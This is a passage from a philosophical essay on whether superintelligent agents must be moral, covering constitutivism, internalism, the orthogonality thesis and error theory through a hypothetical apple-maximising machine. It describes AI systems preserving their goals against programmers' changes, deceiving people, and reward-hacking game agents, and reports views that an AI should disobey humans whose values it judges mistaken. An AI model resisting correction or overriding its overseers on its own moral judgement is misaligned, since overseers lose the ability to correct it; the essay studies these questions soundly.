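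An agent might also reject the claim that it must value itself. The machine that wants apples to exist pursues them because of how its goals are set, but it doesn't have to think those goals make it important. It would destroy itself if doing so led to one more apple.

### Agents and "shmagents"

Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody can be an agent without valuing humanity. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects that this still wouldn't give anyone a reason to value it. He imagines a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks whatever is supposed to be essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that it doesn't really act, it can reply that it is happy to do something similar, and ask why it should be an agent instead.

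Chess illustrates his point. Someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, because the rules define the game. But that is a criticism of her only if she has a reason to play chess rather than another game with similar pieces. In the same way, holes in a roof are a defect in a house but not in a garden sculpture that looks like one. The constitutivist likewise seems to need a reason to be an agent, and that reason would have to come from something other than the nature of agency.

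Constitutivists often reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. To ask why one should be an agent is to ask for a reason, and asking for reasons and acting on them is what agents do, so the shmagent can't ask its question from outside agency. This is a good reply to anyone who actually asks. But being unable to leave a game doesn't by itself give a player a reason to play it well. For example, a prisoner forced to play chess all day may not care whether he wins.

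Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks philosophers have considerably overestimated Enoch's objection because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to supply a reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since people who had no particular reason to become parents still have reasons to feed their children.

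Paakkunainen's reply defends constitutivism as a general approach but leaves open what agency includes. If being an agent means only choosing means to goals, any capable planner is an agent, but nothing moral seems to follow. Morality does follow if agency also requires valuing humanity, but then a capable planner might not be an agent. To show that morality binds every capable planner, a constitutivist needs a single account of agency that applies to all of them and also implies moral norms.

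### An optimiser that never claims to be justified

Imagine a machine that predicts how many apples each available plan would bring it and carries out the best one. It builds a fence around its trees to save apples, and it takes Ben's harvest to get more apples. It never claims that its goal is worthwhile, that Ben ought to leave its fence alone, or that it was entitled to his harvest.

The reply that agency is inescapable works against people who ask for reasons while denying that they have to care about reasons. This machine hasn't asked for reasons. It also hasn't claimed a right that it then denies to Ben, so Gewirth can't show that two of its statements conflict.

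Gewirth would answer that the claims don't have to be spoken. In a passage Toddington quotes, Gewirth says that every agent "implicitly" judges its purposes to be good and claims rights to what it needs. If judging a purpose to be good just means pursuing it, the machine does judge apples to be good, but it can pursue apples and prevent Ben from pursuing them without contradiction. If the judgement has to include a belief that the purpose is justified, the machine could lack that belief and plan just as well.

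Some kinds of inconsistency would make the machine less effective. If it preferred apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a trader could keep exchanging the three fruits with it, charging a little each time, until it had no money left. A skilled optimiser would have good reason to correct this. Treating Ben in a way that it wouldn't want Ben to treat it does the machine no such harm, unless Ben or somebody else can penalise it.

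The machine might even learn to argue about justice, because people give more apples to those who seem to have a right to them. Contradictions between its arguments would matter to it only if its listeners noticed them.

Korsgaard could say that the machine isn't really an agent, because it never asks whether its goal gives it a reason. She says something similar about animals, whose desires she takes to be their wills. This would explain why her argument doesn't apply to the machine, but it wouldn't make the machine any worse at taking Ben's harvest. A more sophisticated machine might well step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and it could answer by working out which choice would bring it the most apples. In Korsgaard's terms, it would then be a law to itself, with getting apples as its law.

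## Whether knowing what is right must motivate

The machine that takes Ben's harvest may be clever enough to work out that taking it is wrong. Suppose it does, and suppose this is an objective moral fact. If knowing such a fact always gave an agent a strong enough motive to act on it, no agent could fully understand morality and still care only about apples. Greater intelligence would then tend to make agents moral, even if acting morally brought them no advantage.

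### Internalism and externalism

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. On this view, if Ada sincerely judges that she ought to return Ben's ladder, she must have at least some motive to return it. Externalists think her judgement will move her only if she also wants something that returning the ladder would achieve, such as doing the right thing or keeping Ben's friendship.

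The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) observes that people ordinarily feel moved to do what they judge right, and that when they change their minds, their motivation usually changes too. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether someone could make a moral judgement and feel no motivation at all to act on it.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* distinguishes a strong version of internalism from a weaker, conditional one. According to strong internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. According to conditional internalism, she is motivated if she meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Suppose a severely depressed man says that he ought to visit his sick mother but feels no inclination to go. Strong internalists must deny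 that he sincerely judges that he ought to go, while conditional internalists can accept that he does, because his depression may mean he doesn't meet their condition.

### Beliefs and desires

Many philosophers doubt that a belief could motivate anyone to act by itself. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, an agent acts only if it has a desire as well as a belief. Ada's belief that there are apples in the cellar leads her to go down there only if she wants apples.

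According to the encyclopedia, the most sophisticated argument for this theory relies on a difference in what philosophers call direction of fit. Suppose a crate holds eight apples. If Ada believes it holds ten, her belief is mistaken and she should change it. If she wants it to hold ten, her desire isn't mistaken, and she may pick two more. A belief should fit the world, while a desire leads an agent to make the world fit it. Humeans conclude that no single state of mind could have both directions of fit.

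Anti-Humeans reply that a single mental state could be both a belief and a desire if the two concerned different propositions. A virtuous person's mental state might be a belief that someone *ought* to help Ben and also a desire that someone *does* help him. They also point out that people who resist a temptation often explain that they believed they had to resist it, without mentioning any desire. Humeans answer that people are unreliable judges of their own motives. The encyclopedia leaves the dispute open.

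On the Humean theory, a belief can motivate only with the help of a separate desire, so a moral belief should sometimes fail to motivate. This makes it hard to hold two other attractive views together, that moral judgements are beliefs and that they necessarily motivate. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that externalists respond by denying that moral judgements necessarily motivate, while other philosophers reject the Humean theory. Noncognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs. They think that someone who calls theft wrong is expressing a desire or a similar attitude, which would explain why the judgement motivates her.

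Noncognitivism makes internalism easy to explain, but gives little reason to hope that a clever machine will discover morality. If calling theft wrong expresses an attitude, the machine could know every fact about theft without having that attitude.

The Humean theory is true by design for at least one kind of agent, the expected-utility maximiser. It keeps its probabilities separate from its utilities, and learning changes only the probabilities. It could become certain that theft is wrong and still value ten stolen apples as much as before. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that if people built an AI system this way, they could swap in any utility function they liked. But he adds that many possible agents, including humans and neural networks, have no clearly separate utility function.

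### When a judgement changes

The philosopher Michael Smith accepts the Humean theory but defends a conditional form of internalism. The encyclopedia illustrates his argument with a debate about abortion between Jones and Thomson. Jones thinks abortion is wrong and has joined protests outside a clinic. Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Internalists can explain this easily, because on their view her motive to protest depended on her judgement that abortion is wrong.

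Externalists need another explanation. Smith argues that only a desire to do whatever is right could make Jones's motivation follow every change of mind. But someone with only this desire would help a friend because helping is right, not because she cares about the friend. Smith calls such a motive "a fetish or moral vice". He thinks a good person cares directly about her friends, justice and equality.

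Externalists reply that a person can want to do right and also care directly about her friends. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that a desire to be moral can lead someone to start helping a person, and her wish to help may then continue independently of that desire. She also sees nothing odd in a general concern with being moral if it includes concern for what is kind, fair and honest. These replies seem to show that externalists can explain Jones's behaviour.

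Even if Smith is right, his argument concerns good and strong-willed people. We expect Jones to change her behaviour because we assume she takes morality seriously. The apple machine doesn't, so we have no such reason to expect its behaviour to change when its moral beliefs do. Smith could replace "good" with "practically rational". But if being practically rational includes being moved by one's moral judgements, the machine may not be practically rational. If it means only being good at planning, Jones's case doesn't show that every good planner would respond as she does.

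### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who appears to understand what morality requires but is not moved by it at all. Externalists such as David Brink use the amoralist to argue against internalism. If an amoralist is even possible, a person can make a moral judgement without any motive to act on it, so strong internalism is false. Bromwich (2013) says that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. Conditional internalism is harder to refute this way, because its defenders can say that such people don't meet the condition.

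Strong internalists reply that the amoralist doesn't really make moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that she uses words like "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean roughly what other people call obligatory. Similarly, a tourist who doesn't revere a spring can call it sacred, meaning that the villagers revere it.

This fits an amoralist who repeats conventional opinions better than one who is an original moral thinker. Suppose a professor argues that everyone around her is wrong about the treatment of animals. She convinces her colleagues with a better argument than anyone has found before, but keeps eating veal and feels no guilt. By "wrong" she can't have meant what other people already called wrong. A strong internalist could say that she meant what others would call wrong if they thought it through. But then she could work out everything that follows from morality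 without making a single moral judgement.

### The orthogonality thesis

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". The image is of a graph with axes at right angles, where a point's position on one axis doesn't tell you its position on the other.

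The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong goes further and says the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what they were. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other goal.

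Armstrong argues that anyone who denies even this would have to name a goal that no efficient agent could have. A human society could then never build an efficient agent with that goal, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years and huge resources. Training and evolution could not produce one either. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. His argument is persuasive, but it concerns which agents could exist and provides little evidence about which ones people are likely to build.

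The Humean theory would support the orthogonality thesis, because a clever agent's beliefs could not then give it new motives by themselves. But Bostrom doesn't rely on the theory. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

1. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs produce.
2. An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own.
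3. It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and to make it pursue any given goal.

A reader in the online discussion *Superintelligence 9* finds it hard to imagine a system with nothing like beliefs or desires, but thinks the possibility of an intelligent system that lacks the relevant moral beliefs is harder to dismiss.

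Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained to maximize a numerical reward. Programmers choose what earns the reward, and the system can become excellent at getting it for almost any choice they make. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in endless circles, collecting rewards without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

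### An argument from moral knowledge

In a paper on the orthogonality thesis and related claims, Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, as one of four challenges. The argument against orthogonality, which Dung also examines, has three premises:

1. There are objective moral facts.
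2. A superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than humans in almost every domain, would know them.
3. Any agent that knows what morality requires is motivated to do it.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. He remarks on how benign the universe would be if it were, since any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would then strive for what is objectively good.

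Each premise is fairly popular on its own. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism about moral motivation and 44.80 per cent towards externalism.

If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would accept both (0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks realists are more likely than non-realists to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. It would be lower still if we counted only strong internalists, because many researchers accept only conditional internalism.

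Philosophers in general are also divided. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* gives 41.01 per cent for internalism and 39.33 per cent for externalism among all 1,429 respondents to the question. A separate comparison with the 2009 survey also counts people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough to answer. In that comparison, internalism fell from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent, while externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent.

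### The realists' case

Some moral realists think the argument succeeds or at least makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that an agent able to take over the world would have to be good at reasoning in general. It would need to know calculus, for example, and that there are no married bachelors. If it can discover facts like these, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to discover moral facts too. It would then stop making paperclips and pursue something worthwhile.

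The blogger thinks that our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine someone who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, yet we would expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. People have also overcome some of their evolved desires by thinking about them, so perhaps a machine could do the same. The blogger gives moral realism about an 85 per cent chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis close to 50 per cent.

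*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, another online essay, gives a more cautious version. It argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing something is wrong usually gives an agent a reason and a motive not to do it. It concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The argument is aimed at the claim that high intelligence barely constrains an agent's goals. The essay concedes that it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist.

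In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, an AI system and an alien can all discover the same correct proof. She thinks that if moral truths are like this, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to agree about them. She calls this natural alignment, meaning that a system shares our values without anyone forcing it to.

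Sekatskaya holds that natural alignment has to be voluntary. A physical law makes things happen, but a moral law only states what an agent ought to do, and a free agent can disobey it. This is a plausible account of obligation, but it weakens the case for expecting good conduct. If a free agent can recognise a moral law and still break it, recognising the law isn't enough to explain why an agent obeys. Sekatskaya says that an AI agent would depart from our values only where we were wrong about morality. To support this, she would have to show that the agent wants to do what it knows it ought to do.

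### Whether a superintelligence would know the moral facts

Even if there are moral facts, an agent may have less use for them than for mathematical facts. An agent that got calculus wrong would build bridges that fell down. It is harder to see which plan would fail because the agent didn't know that pleasure is good. To deceive or persuade people, the agent would need to know what they believe about morality, but not which of those beliefs are true.

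The realist can answer that general reasoning often reveals truths with no practical use. People have proved many theorems about prime numbers without expecting to use them. Nobody has shown that, if moral facts exist, an agent that reasons far better than we do could not discover them. For the sake of argument, we can grant that a superintelligence would answer every moral question correctly.

Häggström's 2021 paper replies to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who imagine a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. He uses their example to show that correct answers may not be enough to motivate the machine. It might learn that killing everyone would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or would cause more suffering than pleasure. It could accept either claim and ask why it should care, since it cares only about winning. Häggström thinks moral realism may be the best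 hope of getting past this reaction, but the realist has to explain why the machine could not ask the same question about an objective moral fact.

One reader of the cautious essay similarly argued that believing an act is wrong under an objectively privileged system is very different from believing, in the ordinary way, that it is wrong. Even someone who holds the ordinary belief may still do the act.

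### Dung's reply

Dung grants strong internalism but argues that it doesn't make a superintelligence safe. He says internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement rather than a prediction about what will happen inside a machine when it learns ethics.

Dung imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns all humans into paperclips without hesitation. Strong internalism doesn't rule this out. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which Dung finds "not comforting." The machine may have used the word "wrong" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or it may have lacked the concept of wrongness.

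The three views describe such a machine differently, but none of them makes it impossible:

| View | What it implies about a machine that answers every moral question correctly and isn't moved |
|---|---|
| Strong internalism | It isn't making sincere moral judgements |
| Conditional internalism | It may be making them, if it doesn't meet the condition |
| Externalism | It may be making them, but has no desire that would lead it to act on them |

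A defender of Häggström's argument could reply that a machine that makes no moral judgements has no moral knowledge, and so is not a superintelligence, which would have all the knowledge there is. But this only changes what we call the machine. It could still win every argument about ethics, predict how people would respond to its conduct and outwit everyone who tried to stop it. On strong internalism, a state counts as a moral judgement only if it motivates. The machine lacks such a state, and better planning would not necessarily supply it. Strong internalism therefore makes it harder to show that the machine would have moral knowledge, which Häggström's argument also requires.

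Brendan Cline says in an abstract on PhilArchive that internalists and externalists usually try to settle their dispute by interpreting our concept of a normative judgement. We might learn from analysing that concept whether to say that the machine *judges* killing to be wrong, but we could not learn from it whether to expect the machine to kill.

Dung's reply works against internalism understood as a claim about concepts. A realist could instead claim that learning the moral facts would cause any mind capable of learning them to gain a new motive. Dung's argument wouldn't refute this causal claim, but the realist would need to support it with evidence about how minds work, not with an analysis of what "ought" means.

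### A motive can be outweighed

Even if learning the moral facts gives every agent some motive to act on them, an agent may still have a stronger motive to do something else.

J. L. Mackie, who denied that there are objective values, attributed to Plato the much more demanding view that anyone who comes to know the Form of the Good, Plato's ultimate standard of value, will pursue it whatever else he wants. On his reading, this is why Plato was willing to trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers today seem to agree that moral motivation does not ordinarily override every other motive. Internalists allow that a competing desire may be stronger.

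Häggström's argument can guarantee good conduct only if moral motives always override an agent's other motives. His 2021 paper includes this assumption by describing internalism as the view that moral knowledge *compels* a sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it. Philosophers who say in surveys that they accept internalism are usually endorsing a much weaker claim.

Suppose that knowing a theft is wrong deters the apple machine as much as losing 4 apples would. It will leave a bag of 3 apples alone and steal a basket of 10. As it becomes more capable, it can steal larger harvests, so this fixed motive will restrain it less often. The motive might instead grow with the size of the theft. If it were as strong as the loss of two apples for each apple stolen, it would always stop the machine from stealing, but at half an apple it never would. Internalism is compatible with all of these strengths.

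The cautious essay accepts that other motives could outweigh the moral one, and that its argument therefore doesn't guarantee that even a perfectly rational agent will be moral. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further. He thinks people often fail to do what they have most reason to do because they are weak-willed, and that a fully rational AI agent would not have this weakness. But a machine that prefers 10 stolen apples to a clear conscience may be doing exactly what it wants when it steals them. To call it irrational, he needs a standard of rationality that requires more than skill at pursuing goals.

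Even an agent that always acted on moral knowledge might not be good for humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a world in which the right thing to do is maximize pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could, including us, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this and thinks that if killing us would be objectively good, we shouldn't try to prevent it. Sekatskaya thinks an AI agent that found our values mistaken would be obliged to disobey us.

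### Why an agent protects its goals

A less capable machine might want apples only because nobody has shown it anything better. But Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, as humans can. They ask why a superintelligence that can think about robbing a bank to win at Go would not also consider whether winning at Go is a worthwhile goal.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider changing its goal. He imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. At that point, its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. It would almost certainly make fewer paperclips if it started caring about ecosystems, so it keeps its old goal. An agent that wants apples has the same reason not to make itself want pears. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and it applies equally to changes that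 others try to make.

Bostrom also mentions exceptions in which an agent might change its goals without a deal or threat. It might want to become compassionate for its own sake, and so change its other goals. It might also delete part of a complicated goal because that part was likely to be worth less than the memory needed to store it. But an agent that wants only apples has no wish to become compassionate, and saving memory wouldn't lead it to care about Ben.

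People seem to change their final goals more easily than this. Bostrom describes someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have a child, knowing that she will come to value the child for its own sake. Dung suggests that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is hard to accept as a general account of final goals, since many people care about their children as deeply as they care about food. His better reply is that AI systems may get their goals through a process independent of their reasoning, even if humans don't.

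The argument from goal preservation also depends on the Humean theory, or something close to it, because it assumes that a consideration can motivate an agent only by appealing to goals the agent already has. If moral knowledge could create a new motive, the paperclip maximiser might come to care about ecosystems without first asking how many paperclips this would produce. Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not move beyond its narrow goal in this way. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had maximising paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer was partly circular, because it assumed that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind.

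Even if the Humean theory is false, goal preservation could keep the machine from acquiring moral knowledge that would motivate it. Suppose the machine predicts that studying ethics deeply would make it stop wanting apples. It then has a reason not to, just as it would have a reason to avoid a programmer who wanted to rewrite it. Its intelligence helps it foresee this danger. But a machine that learned the moral facts before it could foresee their effect would have no chance to avoid them, so the order in which it learned things might matter a great deal.

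Sekatskaya uses a similar idea to explain how an AI agent could remain good. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse the pill even if taking it earned them a reward and had no bad consequences for them. Similarly, she argues, a free AI agent that wholeheartedly identified with human-friendly values would choose not to delete them, even if it could.

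This is a good answer to those who assume that a superintelligence would abandon its moral values as soon as it could. But the people in her example refuse the pill because they already care about babies. For the same kind of reason, the apple machine would refuse a pill that would make it care about Ben.

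## Whether moral facts can hold for an agent with no motive to comply

A machine that would refuse such a pill has no motive to leave Ben's harvest alone and doesn't want one. Most people would still say that it ought to leave the harvest alone, just as they would say that a murderer ought not to kill even if he enjoys killing. The following argument seems to show that they are mistaken:

1. If an agent morally ought to do something, it has a reason to do it, whatever it wants.
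2. An agent has a reason to do something only if doing it connects with motives the agent already has.
3. Some possible agents have no motive that connects with sparing other people.

A reason here means something that counts in favour of an act, which may not be what explains why someone did it. For example, a driver may brake because she mistakes a shadow for a dog, even though nothing counts in favour of braking.

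If all three statements are true, the machine has no reason to spare Ben, so it is not morally required to. The same reasoning then applies to people who do care about others. Ada is fond of Ben, which gives her a reason to leave his apples alone, but she would lose this reason if she stopped being fond of him. If moral requirements are supposed to apply to people whatever they want, a requirement on Ada would have to give her a reason she would keep even then. No reason can do that if all reasons depend on motives, so neither Ada nor anyone else is under a moral requirement, although Ada has good reason to be kind.

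Philosophers call this conclusion error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares it with atheism. Atheists usually accept that believers mean to state a truth when they say that God exists, but think nothing in the world makes this true. Error theorists think the same about statements that an act is wrong. The encyclopedia's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls the underlying conflict the Central Problem and says it has motivated much ethical theory since the 1940s.

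### Why wrongness seems to require a reason

J. L. Mackie defended error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that people who make ordinary moral claims mean to report demands that exist independently of us, and he couldn't see how there could be any. In 1982 he explained that such demands would have to give an agent reasons "independent of that agent's desires or purposes". If they didn't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a thief could admit that theft is wrong and add that its wrongness doesn't matter to him.

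Moral commands seem to be categorical in Kant's sense. A man who enjoys murdering children isn't exempt from the command not to murder them just because obeying it would satisfy none of his desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* observes.

Richard Joyce, another error theorist, makes the point in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) with an unwilling gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid him to throw sand in his opponent's eyes. They apply to him even though he never chose to fight, but he has no real reason to obey them if throwing sand would save his life. Joyce thinks people who call murder wrong mean more than that it breaks some institution's rules, which a murderer might sensibly ignore.

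The way we blame people may also support a link between wrongness and reasons. When we blame someone for robbing Ben, we seem to assume that the robber had a reason not to do it. If every wrong act deserves blame, there must be a reason against every wrong act. However, we don't blame people for everything they had reason not to do. If Ada foolishly sells her harvest too early, we may pity her instead. So blame requires some condition besides a neglected reason, and that condition might be enough by itself. For example, someone might deserve blame because the act came from a character that lacked certain concerns. The apple machine could meet this condition even if it had no reason to spare Ben.

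### Williams on reasons and motives

The second statement in the argument is a form of reasons internalism, the view that an agent has a reason to act only if sound deliberation connects the act to its existing motives. *Internal and external reasons* (Bernard Williams, 1979) is its best-known defence. Reasons internalism is about which reasons exist, unlike motivational internalism, which is about what follows when someone makes a moral judgement.

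Williams thinks that a desire based on a false belief doesn't give a person a reason to act. A man who wants a gin and tonic may mistake petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. People can also have reasons they don't know about. Their motives include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as selfish desires, and deliberation can involve imagining a result vividly or deciding which of two aims matters more. A grower who says she doesn't care about Ben may therefore have a reason to help him if picturing his winter without food would move her.

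Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no sound reasoning from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. If the family says there is a reason for him to join anyway, it is claiming what Williams calls an external reason.

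Williams argues that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts. An external reason could not do this alone, because it is supposed to exist even while Owen is completely unmoved. He would first have to believe he had it. His family might produce that belief, and a wish to enlist, with a stirring speech, but a defender of external reasons wants him to acquire them by deliberating correctly. Deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead him from those motives to a wish to enlist, he already had an internal reason to do so. Otherwise, Williams sees no way for him to acquire the new motive rationally. He concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

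The argument depends on what it means to say that a reason "can" move someone. Ben's hunger would plausibly move the machine if it were fully rational or virtuous. But a virtuous machine might have motives that the actual one lacks, so we can't infer anything from this about the actual machine's motives. We could instead require that a reason be able to move an agent given the motives it actually has. That would support Williams's conclusion, but anyone who believes in external reasons would reject the requirement from the start.

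On another reading of Williams, calling something a reason means that it would explain what an agent did if the agent knew the facts and deliberated soundly, and only the agent's own psychology could explain that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that a reason might explain why an act is good rather than why anyone would do it. Ben's hunger could then explain why it would be good to leave his apples alone, even if it could never explain anything the machine does.

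I think this reply shows that Williams hasn't proved his view. But his opponents still have the difficult task of explaining what mistake an unmoved agent makes. Williams accepts that we can call such an agent cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, but he thinks it is "bluff" to also call it irrational when no reasoning from its motives would change its mind.

### The coherent Caligula

The third statement requires only that an agent without the relevant motives be possible. Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street discuss an imaginary Caligula, based on the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, reasons perfectly and has no conflicting aims. When he reflects further, he only finds better ways to torture people.

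In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics". She accepts that what matters to an agent depends on the values it starts with, so this Caligula would have no reason to stop. That is hard to believe, but she argues that we tend to misimagine such cases. We picture a human tyrant, who probably has some buried sympathy or a wish for friends that his cruelty frustrates. A being with no such motives would be much stranger than any tyrant we know of.

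Michael Smith denies that an agent like this could remain cruel. He thinks that if all agents had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires, they would end up with the same desires, whatever they started with. Each would then have a reason to do what its fully informed self would want. Joyce replies that the desires agents end up with depend on the ones they start with. The apple machine supports Joyce's reply, because it has only one final goal and so has no conflicts to resolve. Constitutivists could rule out this Caligula only by showing that a skilled torturer must be an agent in their sense.

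### Morality and etiquette

Philippa Foot held that moral requirements apply to everyone but denied that they give everyone a reason to comply. Her 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* compares them with rules of etiquette, such as the rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person. The rule applies even to a man who thinks it is nonsense, and he breaks it if he ignores it. But Foot says that he "might be right if he denied that he had reason to do 'what's done'" (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*).

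Foot thinks that people who tell an amoral man he ought to care about justice are using "ought" correctly, but that he need not be irrational if he refuses. If moral demands feel inescapable in a way that etiquette doesn't, this may be because we teach them more strictly. A person can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving downward. Likewise, we may feel that we have to do what is right without there being any special sense in which we "have to".

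On this view, the machine acts wrongly when it takes Ben's harvest, and the argument for error theory fails because an act can be wrong even if the agent has no reason to avoid it. The disadvantage is that the machine can agree that it acts wrongly and still correctly say that it has no reason to stop.

Foot thought that people who care about justice could accept this. She thought Kant was wrong to suppose that all motives other than duty are selfish, because people can care directly about one another and about liberty. Her example is the people of Leningrad, who defended their city through years of siege. They weren't troubled that only their fellow citizens' loyalty, which nothing guaranteed, kept the German army out. This is a good answer to the fear that morality would collapse if it rested on what people happen to care about. It helps much less when we know that someone doesn't share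 the loyalty, as Ben knows about the machine.

Foot later rejected the comparison with etiquette (Women in Parenthesis, 2021, *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers*). Her later theory drew standards of goodness from the way of life of a species. On this view, a wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf, and an unjust person is similarly defective as a human being. It is unclear how this theory would apply to a machine, which belongs to no species with a natural way of life.

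### Moral facts as facts about people's interests

Naturalist realists think that moral facts are objective and belong to the world that science studies. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill abroad and craves milk, but he is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. If he knew all the facts, he would want someone in his position to want clear fluids, so clear fluids would be good for him. Railton takes moral rightness to be roughly what would best serve everyone's interests if each person's counted equally.

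Suppose a well-fed grower steals a basket of apples from Ben, who is hungry. If the theft does her 1 unit of good, does him 5 units of harm and affects nobody else, it is wrong. It is wrong partly because Ben wants to eat, but its wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of theft. Nor does it depend on whether the grower wants to act morally, since changing her motives wouldn't reduce Ben's hunger.

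Like Foot, Railton accepts that a moral requirement can apply to someone who has no reason to follow it. David Brink's *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) also separates what is right from whether a particular agent has reason to do it. Similarly, smoking damages a smoker's lungs even if she doesn't care about them.

Naturalist realism avoids the demands that Mackie found mysterious by identifying wrongness with facts nobody doubts, such as the fact that a theft can damage people's interests. Mackie could object that this isn't what people mean by wrongness, because a thief can recognise all these facts and still ask why they should matter to him. To settle the disagreement, we would have to know whether the idea of morality essentially includes reasons for everyone, or whether people are mistaken in thinking it does.

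A word can stay in use after people discover they were wrong about what it describes. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, but when physicists split atoms they didn't conclude that there were none. In contrast, people who stopped believing in magic concluded that there had never been any witches. The philosopher David Lewis thought moral values might fall between such cases. Strictly speaking, Mackie is right that nothing meets the full description of a moral value, but loosely speaking we can give the name to whatever comes close enough. Lewis thought the choice between these ways of speaking was "mainly a matter of temperament". If so, Railton and Joyce could agree on every fact about the machine, including that it harms Ben, doesn't care and has no reason to care, and disagree only about whether to call what it does wrong.

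### Reasons that do not depend on desires

Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and David Enoch think this gives up too much. They hold that the machine ought to spare Ben and has a reason to, which means rejecting Williams's view of reasons. They are often called robust realists because they think there are objective truths about reasons that we can't reduce to natural facts.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit considers someone who could easily avoid a period of future agony but has no desire to avoid it, even after thinking carefully about what it will be like. If reasons depend on motives, this person has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit finds that incredible, since what agony is like seems to be reason enough. Williams discusses a man who needs medicine but denies any interest in his health. He says we usually suspect that the man wants to be well at some level. If the man really doesn't,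 and no sound deliberation would change this, Williams accepts that he has no internal reason to take the medicine.

Many people will agree with Parfit here. But an egoist could accept that pain gives the person who will suffer it a reason to avoid it, whatever that person wants, and still deny that Ben's agony gives anyone but Ben a reason.

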